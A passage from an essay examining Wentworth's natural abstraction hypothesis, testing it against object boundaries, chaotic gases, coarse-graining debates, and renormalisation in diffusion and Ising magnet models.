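This also explains why the boundary survives the turnover of molecules. The rule tracks an arrangement, which outlasts the molecules in it. When the flower rots, the arrangement disappears and the boundary can end.

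The comparison in step 4 is essential because having a summary does not make something an object. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) proved in *Causal blankets* that however we split a system in two, there is a unique smallest summary of what each part contributes to predicting the other's next step, so even a random lump of air has one.

The noisy zone in step 2 also matters. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) simulated chemical spots that grow, divide and die, and tested whether anything at a spot's edge makes its inside independent of its outside. Taking into account the flow of chemicals across the edge raised the measured dependence by 73%, because the flow depends on the concentrations on both sides. Taking into account the concentrations at the edge lowered it by only 19%. A band of the surroundings about as thick as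 the spot's radius did separate the inside from what lay beyond. In this system, then, the chemistry determines how distant something must be to count as far away, which is encouraging for the nested reply.

Wentworth discussed two difficulties with his rule. The first is that microwaves, for example, might carry details of the flower's interior past any fixed distance. He answered that the program can count the microwaves as nearby variables, since noise destroys their information when they hit anything except an instrument built to detect them. He added that in a full model of the world, the distant variables would be the ones inside other objects. His answer works for a garden without a scanner, but it means that the program has to find the boundaries of the flower and the other objects together.

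The second difficulty is that the rule measures information, which requires uncertainty. Someone who knew the position of every molecule in a deterministic garden would have nothing left to learn, yet Wentworth thought they should still be able to use the concept of a flower. He therefore suggested the summary also cover interventions, as in his definition for planning. This makes the rule depend less on what a particular observer knows.

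### Petals, halves and cubic metres of air

One reader objected that a petal is an object too, and that people can even refer to "this cubic meter of air". The reader asked how the program could identify which of these the user meant. Wentworth agreed about the petal. He expected a boundary that follows one petal to be locally minimal as well, and the user's drawing shows whether they mean the petal or the whole flower.

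He denied that the north half of the flower has a locally minimal boundary. He did not derive this, but the geometry makes it plausible. A petal joins the flower at a narrow base, where few of its cells touch the rest of the flower. A cut through the middle of the flower crosses much more tissue, and the two sides share many details, such as the paths of veins. Moving the cut away from the middle will usually shorten it and reduce what the sides share, so the summary gets smaller.

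The cubic metre of air fails as a natural abstraction because the air keeps no arrangement of its own, so no boundary through it stands out from slightly different ones. Five minutes later, "the same cubic metre" could mean the same region of space, the same molecules, or the region the wind has carried them to. Wentworth saw no natural way to choose among these.

If this is right, the garden contains objects at the scales of cells, petals and flowers, but none at most of the sizes in between. The nested reply needs this, because a gardener removing a damaged petal and a visitor admiring the flower can then each find an object at their own scale. And if the petals, stem and other parts each have an exact summary for everything outside themselves, those summaries jointly determine the flower's summary.

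Wentworth did concede some subjectivity. He imagined a culture with a word for the north half of a flower, perhaps because that half gets more sun and so carries information about other things these people care about. "The subjectivity is in picking which 'far-away' things we're interested in," he wrote. He still thought the choice was highly constrained, and pointed out that no real culture has such a word.

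People do have a name for the northern half of the Earth, however, and they find it useful partly because of how sunlight produces the seasons. The Earth has no narrow neck at the equator, so the Northern Hemisphere is unlikely to have a locally minimal boundary. When another comment raised the similar example of the seat of a chair made from a single piece of plastic, Wentworth suggested that people keep track of the seat by keeping track of the chair. The hemisphere could likewise be a natural object, the Earth, plus a human rule for dividing it.

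### The flower minus one cell

A harder example from the same discussion is "the flower except for cell #13749788206". Wentworth accepted it as a well-defined object. It is strange, but a person who had to find the flower minus that cell tomorrow would understand the task.

The number of such objects is a problem. A flower with ten million cells has ten million versions that lack one cell, and about fifty trillion that lack two. Wentworth hoped that a user could draw a rough boundary and let the program move it to the closest local minimum. With so many minima close together, the program could move a slightly careless boundary to one that leaves out several cells.

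Whether these versions are local minima depends on what counts as a small shift in step 4, which Wentworth did not specify. Shifting the boundary by a few molecules would cut through the missing cell or one of its neighbours, splitting up a lasting arrangement and making the summary larger. By that standard, the flower minus one cell is an object. But if a small shift can be as large as a cell, we can put the missing cell back. This would probably shrink the summary, which would no longer have to include the information about the missing one in the neighbouring cells. The flower minus one cell would then no longer count as an object, but the whole flower still would. The size of the permitted shift therefore selects a scale, and everyone who uses the same size should find the same objects.

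Another possible remedy in Wentworth's essay is to add the complexity of the boundary to the size of the summary. He suggested this to exclude a boundary that weaves around every particle that touches the flower, which might need an even smaller summary than the flower's own boundary. It would also count against a boundary that leaves out one cell, since specifying one cell out of ten million takes about 23 bits.

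But someone has to set this penalty by choosing a language for describing boundaries and deciding how many bits of summary one bit of boundary is worth. The figure of 23 bits is for a language in which the cells already have numbers. A language based on molecular coordinates would give a different figure, and one with a special word for the odd boundary could describe it in a few bits.

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) formalizes such a penalty for cellular automata, grids of cells that all update by the same local rule. To find out what becomes of a region, one changes its contents and looks for later regions from which the change can be recovered. A later region qualifies only if a short program can locate it. The choice of programming language matters little for large differences, because the lengths of the shortest programs in any two languages differ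 by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 23 bits could easily fall within that margin. The user also still chooses thresholds, such as the maximum program length, so Doubrovinski relies on features that persist over a wide range of thresholds.

One example is a rule that turns a cell on when an odd number of its four neighbours are on. Doubrovinski proved that under this rule a square pattern with sides of q cells splits into four separate descendants by step q, and that this holds over a range of thresholds about q² bits wide. But the penalty doesn't exclude every strange region. A region made of half the eastern descendant and half the western one is as large as the original pattern, can be easily located by a short program, and determines the original exactly. To exclude it, Doubrovinski has to add a separate requirement that regions be connected.

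The same system has no preferred scale. Doubrovinski counts a scale as preferred if, for regions of that size, changes inside the region reach its descendant in full while changes just outside it have almost no effect there. Under the system's rule, every region of a given shape does equally well or badly, whatever the pattern inside it. Doubrovinski suggests that a world with preferred scales would need something like self-repairing membranes, but has not yet constructed a rule that provably has them. The garden therefore has several scales because of facts about gardens and our physics, not because the definition of a summary implies them.

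### Programs that look for boundaries

Wentworth had no working test of his rule. He suggested trying it on a wave, which takes much less computation to simulate than a flower but, like a flower, moves and keeps changing its particles. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) ran a related method on something similar, a flame travelling along a fuse.

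The algorithm labels each small element of a system, at each moment, as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. Labels can change, but an element can't go from object to environment without first joining the boundary. A few hidden variables describe what each group does collectively. The object and environment can affect each other only through the boundary.

Many sets of labels meet these conditions, so Beck and Ramstead prefer those that give the simplest description of the whole system. Wentworth instead scores a boundary by the information that has to cross it. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues had argued that when people draw conclusions about real boundaries from Markov blankets, the conclusions depend mostly on extra premises rather than on the mathematics. The preference for simplicity is such a premise, as Beck and Ramstead acknowledge. They claim only that good labels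 help with prediction, generalisation and data compression.

The fuse experiment used 200 simulated flames, each recorded at 200 places and 800 moments. The algorithm usually labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary, and it stopped finding an object when a flame went out. Some runs labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these solutions scored worse.

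The results for Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide, were less clear-cut. In the most common solution, the moving balls were the object, whichever side they were on, and the nearly stationary balls were the environment. In the second most common, the stationary balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead note that people also tend to see the cradle in one of these two ways, but the two solutions still divide the same balls, moving in the same way, into different parts.

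The user's choices included how many objects to allow, how many hidden variables to give each, and how many "roles" elements with the same label could play. For the fuse, Beck and Ramstead allowed four dimensions for each set of hidden variables and twelve roles in total. They trained the model for 50 passes through the data, repeated this at least ten times, and reported the run with the best score.

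Other methods also leave choices to the user. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proposed enlarging a system until adding more variables no longer improves predictions of its future. The paper acknowledged that the choice of timescale is critical, because the relevant regularities may be invisible over very short or very long times. *Towards chemistries in dynamical systems* (Biehl and Virgo, 2026) studied gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. A glider has sixteen shapes if the observer counts different orientations and mirror images separately, and two if not.

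Beck and Ramstead's last test was a simulated cell made of particles that attract and repel one another. They allowed up to eleven objects, and the algorithm found five: a disordered early state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It labelled the membrane as a different object once it grew whip-like arms. It might likewise label a flower as a different object once it bloomed, whereas Wentworth wanted his program to recognise the same flower throughout. Each particle also has only one label at a time, so the algorithm can't assign it to both the nucleus and the whole cell. To find both a petal and its flower, someone would have to run the algorithm more than once, using the settings to steer it towards each scale.

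## A box of gas watched for a nanosecond, a minute and a day

A gas in a sealed box is useful for measuring how fast detail fades, though it has no petals or membranes for a program to find. Elapsed time takes the place of distance. The system is the gas now, and the far variables are its state later. The complete state of the gas at any moment in between is a boundary, because the past can affect the future only through it.

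Wentworth's slides for *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* use the gas law PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas without describing individual molecules. But in classical mechanics, the exact state at one moment determines the exact state at every later moment, so no information disappears. A summary can be smaller than the full state only because nobody knows that state with unlimited precision. How long a measurement stays useful therefore depends on how fast collisions magnify its errors.

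### How long a measured position lasts

According to Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, a molecule of air at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ m across, moves at about 500 m/s and collides about five billion times a second. Between collisions it travels about 10⁻⁷ m, or about 300 times its width, in 0.2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

Suppose we are wrong by a small distance δ about where two molecules of diameter d touch. The angle at which we expect them to bounce off is then wrong by roughly δ/d. Over a free path of length l, the error grows to δl/d, so each collision multiplies it by about 300. Once the error is as large as a molecule, we can't tell which molecule ours will hit next, and we have lost track of it. The number of collisions this takes is

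ln(d/δ) / ln(300).

If an instrument located every molecule to within 10⁻¹² m, we could follow one for a single collision, or 0.2 nanoseconds. An instrument a thousand times finer, accurate to the width of a proton, would extend this to 0.4 nanoseconds. Even an error of 10⁻³⁵ m, a scale at which many physicists doubt that length has any meaning, would grow to the size of a molecule in about two nanoseconds. Givental prefers a more cautious growth factor of 10 per collision, which gives five nanoseconds. In either case, the time we can follow a molecule grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so a thousandfold improvement adds well under a nanosecond.

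Detailed calculations have the same form. In *Kinetic Theory Estimates for the Kolmogorov-Sinai Entropy and the Largest Lyapunov Exponents*, errors in a thin gas grow at a rate proportional to the collision rate times the logarithm of how thin the gas is. Simulations of hard spheres in *Largest Lyapunov Exponent for Many Particle Systems at Low Densities* agree with calculations of this rate.

Quantum mechanics sets a stricter limit. The more precisely we fix a molecule's position, the less certain its sideways motion becomes, so the best we can do is balance the two. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated that for nitrogen even the best balance leaves an error of 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ m by the next collision, about nine times the width of a molecule. They assumed a longer free path than Givental, but with Givental's figures their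 formula still gives an error four molecules wide. We therefore can't reliably predict which molecule ours will hit next with any instrument. By the same formula, quantum uncertainty makes a game of billiards unpredictable after about eight collisions.

### Three summaries of the same gas

Before the first collisions, the only adequate description of the gas is the position and velocity of every molecule, which takes six numbers each. A cubic micrometre of air contains about 28 million molecules, so describing it takes about 170 million numbers.

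After about a nanosecond and a handful of collisions, five numbers are enough to describe the same cubic micrometre: its density, its temperature and the three components of its flow. These persist because collisions redistribute momentum and energy among the molecules without changing the total number of molecules, their total momentum or their total energy. The totals for a small patch of gas change only when molecules, momentum or energy cross its edges, which takes many collisions.

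Diffusion eventually evens out the differences between patches. A molecule's path is a random walk, so the time this takes grows with the square of the distance. With Givental's figures, a difference in still air shrinks to about a third of its size in about 6 milliseconds across a millimetre, 0.6 seconds across a centimetre, a minute across ten centimetres, and 1.7 hours across a metre. Differences in temperature and flow fade at similar rates. After a day, the differences across a one-metre box are less than a millionth of what they were. If the box is sealed and insulated, practically everything that anyone can then predict about the gas follows from its energy, volume and number of molecules.

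| Summary | When it takes over in a one-metre box | Process that sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity of each molecule | At the start | None |
| Local density, flow and temperature | After about a nanosecond | Collisions magnify errors and redistribute velocities |
| Total energy, number of molecules and volume | After several hours | Diffusion, friction and heat conduction even out the patches |

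Each summary determines the next. Averaging the molecules in a patch gives its density, flow and temperature, and adding up the patches gives the totals. *What Is a Macrostate?* notes that physicists generally believe coarser descriptions of a gas follow from finer ones in this way, and can sometimes prove it.

The gas keeps changing throughout the apparent scale gap between the first change and the last, which takes roughly ten trillion times as long to arrive. After 0.6 seconds, a detailed description of the box needs about a million patches, each a centimetre wide. After a minute, a thousand patches of ten centimetres are enough. An agent predicting the gas one second ahead and another predicting it one minute ahead will both use density, flow and temperature, but at different resolutions, so they won't share a single summary. This difference is a milder problem for the nested reply than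 it might have been, because either agent can average the finer description to get the coarser one.

The summary also depends on tolerance, as a bet about a similar box illustrates. *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds* describes a box one metre wide that contains one mole of argon, about 6 × 10²³ atoms. A forecaster knows the position and velocity of every atom, except that one atom is out of place by 10⁻¹⁰ m, and must predict which half of the box will contain more atoms 20 seconds later. One party to the bet thought chaos would make this a coin toss. The other expected more than 99.999% accuracy, because with so many atoms some structure ought to survive.

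The best candidates for such a structure were standing sound waves, which can outlast a great many collisions, but nobody in the discussion could work out how fast they would die away. The two halves typically differ by about one part in a trillion, so the average density is enough for nearly every purpose. Whatever else survives matters only to someone who needs to know that tiny difference.

### The agent who wants one particle

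In 2024, Martín Soto asked Wentworth whether natural abstractions depend on goals. Soto suggested that pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns, but that it would be useless to someone who cared about "this exact particle's position".

Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume would be natural even for that person, because those quantities help predict the gas's later state, which includes the particle's position. He made an exception for someone who wants to know only a fine detail of the position, such as its tenth binary digit. In that case no measurement helps, and the best summary is empty.

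Soto objected that all the molecules behave alike, so knowing the pressure doesn't help us locate any particular one. Someone looking for a particle would rather group the states of the gas by that particle's position than by pressure. Wentworth answered that people can't choose their groupings so freely, because their instruments determine which states they can tell apart, and they can only choose to discard more information. He argued that without extremely precise measurements, chaos prevents anyone from predicting the particle's later position better than they could from the gas's pressure, temperature and volume.

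*Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* generalizes the argument from finite precision. If a function is chosen at random from all those that turn a million input bits into one output bit, someone who knows all but 50 of the input bits still knows almost nothing about the output. The unknown bits leave 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, and almost exactly half of them give each answer. Chaos has a similar effect in a gas, where later positions depend on more and more digits of the starting state. Energy is an exception because the gas conserves it, so a small error in the energy stays small. According to the essay, even a superintelligence measures with finite precision, so it would track the energy as a human physicist does.

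Soto concluded instead that natural abstractions depend on the observer's instruments. They may also depend on the observer's goals, if a summary has to serve one chosen variable rather than everything the agent can detect. Wentworth answered, "Yup, that all sounds right," and added that a generally intelligent agent could pick up other abstractions when it needed them.

The figures for air suggest that Wentworth's first answer was too strong. We lose track of a molecule's exact position almost at once, but we can predict its rough position for far longer. A participant in the argon discussion worked out that a molecule in ordinary air has about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in 20 seconds but ends up only about 3 cm from where it started, because most of its steps cancel out. Pressure, temperature and volume give no information about where in a one-metre box the molecule is, but knowing where it started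 would narrow the search to roughly a thousandth of the box.

Wentworth said that these three variables are a summary "to very good approximation", and for the gas as a whole they are. But the box contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and an approximation can be excellent for nearly all of them while omitting everything we know about one. His answer becomes correct for this case after several hours, when that molecule could be anywhere in the box.

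### What sharper instruments change

The argument from distance still holds when an agent has a better microscope and uses molecular positions. Her advantage is brief because the time over which she can predict grows only with the logarithm of her precision. If she and an agent with only a thermometer and a pressure gauge both try to predict the state of the box tomorrow, her extra measurements don't help, and both should settle on the same few numbers. To predict the next tenth of a nanosecond she needs more detail, but so would anyone else with that task. In this respect she is just at an earlier layer, which is how the nested reply describes her.

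Prior beliefs also matter less with time. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (te Vrugt, 2021) describes an example from the philosopher Wayne Myrvold. Alice believes a gas started in the left half of a box, and Bob believes it started in the right half. Once the gas has had time to spread, their beliefs lead to the same predictions for every large-scale measurement they could feasibly make. The exceptions are beliefs so detailed that they specify the arrangement of the molecules.

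The earliest layer supports the nested reply less than the later ones do. Before any collisions, the summary is a list of every molecule in the region of interest. All agents who need to predict each molecule will agree on it, but only because it leaves nothing out. The reply becomes informative after about a nanosecond, when the list shrinks to five numbers per patch.

Instruments can also differ in what they measure. Suppose the nitrogen in the left half of a box contains a rare isotope, and only one of two observers has a detector for it. That observer watches the isotope spread for hours. The other, whose pressure and temperature gauges are equally precise, sees no change. Both watch the same box for the same time, so a difference in scale can't explain why their summaries differ.

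In this example, the better-equipped observer could work out the other's summary by ignoring the isotope. But if each had a detector for a different isotope, neither could work out the other's, just as neither person could in the house with two windows. The world still determines how each isotope spreads, but not which one an observer can detect, so Soto's conclusion still holds despite the nested reply.

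### Is the grouping imposed on the gas?

Some critics think the problem starts earlier, when physicists decide how to describe the gas. Physicists get from molecules to quantities such as temperature and entropy by *coarse-graining*, which means grouping many detailed states into one less detailed state. Entropy measures how many detailed states a description allows. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many of these states. To get a finite count, physicists divide the possibilities into small cells, whose size classical mechanics does not determine.

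Worse, the entropy of the exact probabilities never changes in an isolated gas, and only the coarse-grained entropy can rise. The physicist J. Willard Gibbs compared this to a drop of ink in water. The ink stretches into ever finer threads without changing its volume, and the water looks evenly blue only to someone who can't see the threads. The critics conclude that the gas has no natural abstractions of its own. In their view, people impose abstractions by choosing a coarse-graining, and observers with other interests or instruments could choose differently.

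The size of the cells makes little difference. If a gas of N molecules expands to twice its volume, each molecule has twice as many cells available, so the number of possible arrangements grows by a factor of 2^N and the change in entropy is the same whether the cells are large or small. *Coarse-graining and symplectic non-squeezing* (2021) makes the general point that physicists have considerable freedom in choosing a coarse-graining, but the measurable quantities they end up with do not depend on the choice.

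The choice of which quantities to divide into cells matters more. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) considers two common justifications for using cells, that our observations have limited precision and that the microscopic and macroscopic scales are objectively separate. Neither explains why dividing up positions and momenta works but dividing up energies doesn't.

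Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, offers a better justification for coarse-graining. She rejects the appeal to imprecise measurement, which would make coarse-graining a fact about us. Imprecision isn't enough, because the quantities we can measure may not follow any law of their own. It isn't necessary either, because physicists derive the equations for a gas without first looking up the resolution of their instruments, and a better microscope would be unlikely to change the derivation.

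Her criterion is *autonomy*. A coarse-graining is justified if we can predict the variables it keeps from those variables alone. Her example of a description that probably fails is the average position of everyone in Cambridge. We can calculate it, but to predict it an hour ahead we would have to follow every person and average again. The local density of a gas meets the criterion because density, flow and temperature together obey equations that don't include individual molecules.

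One can test for autonomy by making the same prediction in two ways. One way is to follow the full probabilities for the molecules and coarse-grain once at the end, and the other is to coarse-grain after every short step. If the results agree, the discarded details made no difference. Agreement requires a starting state without discarded details that will matter later. It also requires a scale gap in time, meaning that the influence of discarded details fades before the retained variables have changed much.

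te Vrugt points out that physicists already know how to find such variables. They look for slow ones, chiefly the quantities that the system conserves. In a gas these are the number of molecules, momentum and energy, exactly the quantities that survive the first nanosecond. *Coarse grains* comes to a similar view from another direction. It accepts that no law of nature defines the groups, but derives them from how the system moves. The groups mostly turn out to be regions of space, because particles tend to affect only their neighbours.

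Glass is good evidence that coarse-graining does not create the behaviour it describes. te Vrugt explains that physicists treat a cooling liquid with the same method as a gas, keeping its density and flow and discarding other quantities. But in a dense enough liquid the molecules trap one another, some of the discarded quantities also change slowly, and their influence never fades. The equations then predict that the liquid may never reach equilibrium. If coarse-graining alone made systems appear to reach equilibrium, it would have done so here.

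Robertson's defence therefore answers the charge that any grouping would have done. The gas decides which groupings obey laws of their own.

### What autonomy does not choose

Several descriptions of the same gas pass Robertson's test. The molecules obey the laws of mechanics, the local density, flow and temperature obey the equations of fluids, and the total energy stays constant. The rough position of a labelled molecule also passes, because its probability distribution follows the diffusion equation. Soto's particle-seeker and an engineer reading a pressure gauge may be interested in the same box over the same 20 seconds, and both their variables pass. The nested reply requires more than one description to pass, but something other than autonomy then has to select the one an agent uses.

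According to *What Is a Macrostate?*, any set of observable quantities has a unique coarsest refinement that gives the best statistical predictions of those quantities. The dynamics determine the refinement, but someone has to supply the starting set.

Robertson concedes that a creature the size of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that can sort single molecules, might not find the rise of entropy an obvious regularity. She also accepts that our abilities influence which patterns we notice and find useful. She denies only that this makes coarse-grained quantities more dependent on people than the rest of science. That is enough to defend the physics of gases, but natural abstractions are supposed to be the ones that very different minds will use, including a mind like the demon's. Te Vrugt adds that some coarse-grainings do rest on human limits, as when engineers leave small eddies out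 of a simulation because their computers are too slow.

The assumption about the starting state can fail as well. In the spin-echo experiment, atomic nuclei that act like tiny magnets rotate in step and then drift out of step until their combined signal vanishes. A radio pulse brings them back into step, and the signal returns. The order had survived in the relations between the nuclei, which the coarse-grained description discards. Robertson replies that we should not expect coarse-graining to work when those relations matter, and that they usually don't, because "nature is kind". But an experimenter with a radio transmitter can make the discarded details matter, much as the row-hammer attacker does with a memory chip.

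## A diffusing particle and a magnet seen at lower resolution

The last section estimated how long anyone can keep track of a molecule. In two systems simpler than a gas, a particle hopping at random and a grid of tiny magnets, we can calculate more exactly what information survives when an observer waits longer or sees less. In the grid, a strip of adjustable width also serves as Wentworth's neighbourhood, separating one part of the magnet from the surroundings which that part is used to predict.

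### How sharply data pin down a parameter

*Fisher information* measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. If repeated readings of a position scatter around the true value in a bell curve of width w, each reading contributes 1/w² of Fisher information, and the smallest error achievable with N readings is w/√N. According to *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026), instrument blur of width γ reduces the information to a fraction 1/(1 + (γ/w)²) of its original value. If the blur is as wide as the scatter, half the information remains, and the observer needs twice as many readings to reach the same error.

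To measure how much data reveal about a parameter, we change it slightly and calculate how much the probabilities of the possible data change. We can do the same for any combination of parameters, such as raising one while lowering another. If the probabilities barely change, the data reveal little about that combination, and predicting such data hardly requires knowing the combination's value.

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, applied this measure to particles that hop along a line of sites. All the particles start at one site. At each step a particle stays put or moves up to three sites left or right, and seven parameters give the chance of each option. The chances need not add up to one, so the number of particles can grow or shrink.

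After one step, the share of particles at each site is the chance of the move that leads there, so an observer can measure all seven parameters equally well. After many steps, a huge number of routes lead to the same site, and very different rules can give almost the same result. For example, suppose one particle stays put, moves one site left or moves one site right, each with chance 1/3. Another stays put with chance 7/12, moves one site with chance 1/6 each way, and moves two sites with chance 1/24 each way. After one step, the first is at its starting point 33% of the time and the second 58%. After 100 steps, the figures are 4.88% and 4.89%.

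Machta and colleagues found that a few combinations remain easy to measure. The easiest is the rate at which the number of particles grows, followed by the drift, or average movement per step, and the diffusion constant, which describes how fast the particles spread out. Finer features of the rule, such as whether long hops to the right are more common than long hops to the left, are much harder to measure.

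*Information loss under coarse-graining* (Raju, Machta and Sethna, 2017) uses a different observer, who records a single path of fixed length but notes the position only every n steps. The information about drift stays the same, because the best estimate of drift uses only the two ends of the path. The information about the diffusion constant falls, because estimating it uses the separate movements between readings, and there are now fewer of them. The table gives the change in Fisher information when the observer in each calculation becomes a hundred times slower.

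| Quantity | Snapshot taken 100 times later | One path, read every 100th step |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in particle number | 1,000 times as much | Not in the model |
| Drift | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| Diffusion constant | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| Lopsidedness of the hops | 1/1,000 | 1/10,000 |
| Frequency of unusually long hops | 1/100,000 | 1/1,000,000 |

The columns differ because a later snapshot is a new experiment, while the thinned-out path is the original experiment with data missing. But in both, each quantity falls behind the one above it by a factor of 100, the same factor by which the observer slowed down. The order of importance is therefore the same for both observers.

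This explains why the same diffusion equation works for so many substances. The equation describes the molecules only through terms for growth, drift and diffusion. Machta and colleagues point out that nobody could work out the bond angle of a water molecule from a diffusion measurement, or would need the angle to predict one. *Renormalization of Interacting Random Graph Models* (2025) describes the same effect in the equation's coefficients. As we average over longer distances, the coefficient of the ordinary diffusion term stays roughly constant and that of the next term shrinks. The averaging distance is the resolution of the description, so the result is relative to scale, as the nested reply requires.

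The seven original parameters remain real and useful, since anyone who watches single steps needs all of them. Machta and colleagues also warn against expecting an order of importance when researchers design a separate experiment to isolate each parameter. Fisher information concerns the rules a system follows, whereas Wentworth's summaries mostly concern its state. The particle example shows that slower observers can share a simpler theory, which is slightly different from sharing a summary of where the particle is now.

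### A magnet with most of its sites hidden

The *Ising model* is a simplified magnet. Each site on a square grid holds a *spin*, which points up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to line up, while heat flips them at random. Below a critical temperature, most spins point the same way, so the grid as a whole is magnetic. Above it, about half point each way.

Machta and colleagues simulated a 64 × 64 grid of spins at the critical temperature with 13 parameters. One was the strength of an outside magnetic field, and the others were how strongly each spin was coupled to spins at various nearby positions. To lower the resolution, they hid every other site, like keeping only the black squares of a chessboard, then hid half of the remaining sites, and so on. The hidden spins continued to influence the visible ones.

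With every spin visible, two combinations of parameters were already easier to measure than the other eleven. One was the outside field, and the other was how far the couplings put the magnet from its critical temperature. A magnet at that temperature is extremely sensitive to both. The other eleven were about equally easy to measure. As sites disappeared, the information about the first two hardly changed, but the information about the rest fell sharply. In theory, the information should halve each round for the slowest of these to fade, and fall by 7/8 or 31/32 for faster ones, which agrees with the simulation. At those rates, after six rounds, when the visible sites are eight spacings apart, 1/64 of the information is left for the slowest, and about 1/260,000 and one billionth for the others.

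Whether the first two survive depends on the magnet's *correlation length*, the distance over which two spins' fluctuations are noticeably related. Well above the critical temperature, it is a few sites or less. In this model it is inversely proportional to the distance from the critical temperature, so it is ten times longer in a magnet 1% away than in one 10% away. The visible sites keep their information about field and temperature until the gaps between them are about as large as the correlation length.

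A magnet away from its critical temperature has a length that anyone can measure, whatever their interests, and distances much longer than this length differ in kind from shorter ones. This helps the nested reply, because a critic could object that Wentworth's definition leaves someone to decide what counts as far away.

### Renormalisation and the buffer zone

Hiding sites is one way of coarsening a magnet. Physicists more often use *renormalisation*, which replaces groups of variables with new ones and then works out what rules the new variables follow. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, describe the usual version, which goes like this for the Ising model:

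1. Divide the grid into blocks, for example of 2 × 2 spins.
2. Replace each block with one new spin according to a rule, such as a majority vote.
3. Find the couplings between the new spins that give them the right probabilities.
4. Treat the result as a new magnet and start again.

The couplings change with each round. A magnet that starts 1% above its critical temperature behaves, after four rounds of halving the resolution, like one roughly 16% above. Parameters whose effect grows in this way are *relevant*, and those whose effect fades are *irrelevant*. Two magnets with very different fine-scale couplings can therefore end up differing only in temperature and field. Physicists call this *universality*. It extends to a fluid turning to vapour and a mixture of two liquids separating, whose fluctuations near their critical points have the same statistics as those of the Ising model.

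The resemblance disappears at close range. Machta and colleagues note that the simplest Ising model poorly describes a liquid mixture at the scale of molecules, and even a real magnet at the scale of atoms. So an agent working at these scales needs concepts specific to the material, while a distant one can reuse the same few concepts for many materials. The nested reply allows for both kinds of concept, but a mind has many more occasions to learn the reusable ones.

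The majority vote in step 2 was a physicist's guess. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, used a program to find the rule. The program divides the grid into a block, a *buffer* around it, and the environment beyond. Among summaries of the block of a given size, it looks for the one that carries the most information about the environment. The buffer keeps the spins right next to the block out of the environment, because they are always closely related to the block and would otherwise mask long-range relationships.

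The buffer is an explicit version of Wentworth's neighbourhood. Wentworth wants the smallest summary that loses no information, whereas the program finds the best summary that fits in a fixed number of bits.

For 2 × 2 blocks, the program gave all four spins equal weight, which amounts to the physicists' majority vote. For larger blocks, it gave most weight to the spins along the edge. This makes sense because, when only adjacent spins interact, the edge of a block separates its interior from the outside. With no buffer, the edge spins form an exact summary. They make up 12 of the 16 spins in a 4 × 4 block and 396 of the 10,000 in a 100 × 100 block.

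That partly answers the worry that a summary at very close range is nearly the whole detailed state. This is true for a small block, but for a large one the closest possible boundary leaves out 96% of the spins, even without noise or distance.

*Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (2026) bases a definition of renormalisation on this case. Each step must preserve all the information that a region shares with everything outside it, which is equivalent to being able to undo the step by an operation on that region alone. For the magnet, someone who knows only the edge spins can fill in the interior at random with the right probabilities. The result won't be the original arrangement, but nobody outside could detect the substitution.

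The program's more impressive result was for *dimers*, which are like dominoes covering a grid so that each site belongs to exactly one domino. Physicists had discovered, through rather indirect mathematics, that the large-scale behaviour of dimers is best described by something resembling an electric field. The program found these fields from samples alone. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then added pairs of spins that matched each other but had no connection to the dimers or to other pairs. The program ignored them despite their conspicuous pattern, because the spins in a pair carry no information about anything outside it. But if we shrank the neighbourhood until the two spins in a pair counted as far apart, a summary of either spin would have to include its value. Whether the spins are noise or signal therefore depends on the choice of neighbourhood, much as the nested reply claims.

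Similar methods work for time. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) reviews versions for finding the features of a changing system that have the longest-lasting effects.

### Wide buffers and narrow ones

Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, proved that a wide buffer singles out the most relevant quantity in the renormalisation sense. They considered a system at its critical point on a long cylinder, divided along its length into a block, a buffer and an environment. If the buffer is much longer than the cylinder's circumference, the best heavily compressed summary depends only on a single number computed from the block. For the Ising model, this number is the magnetisation, or balance of up and down spins, at the block's edge. Numerical results on a cylinder three sites around showed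 excellent agreement with the prediction.

A short buffer lets through features other than magnetisation. The next most relevant in the Ising model is the local energy, which reflects how well neighbouring spins agree. Each feature's correlation with the environment shrinks exponentially as the buffer gets longer, but at its own rate. With the standard values for this magnet, the correlation for energy is a quarter as strong as for magnetisation when the buffer is a quarter as long as the circumference, and only 0.4% as strong when the two lengths are equal. An agent close to the block therefore has a use for both quantities, while a more distant agent has a use only for magnetisation. As with the gravity of a lump, the weaker correlation never vanishes completely, so the distant agent can leave energy out of its summary only if it tolerates some error.

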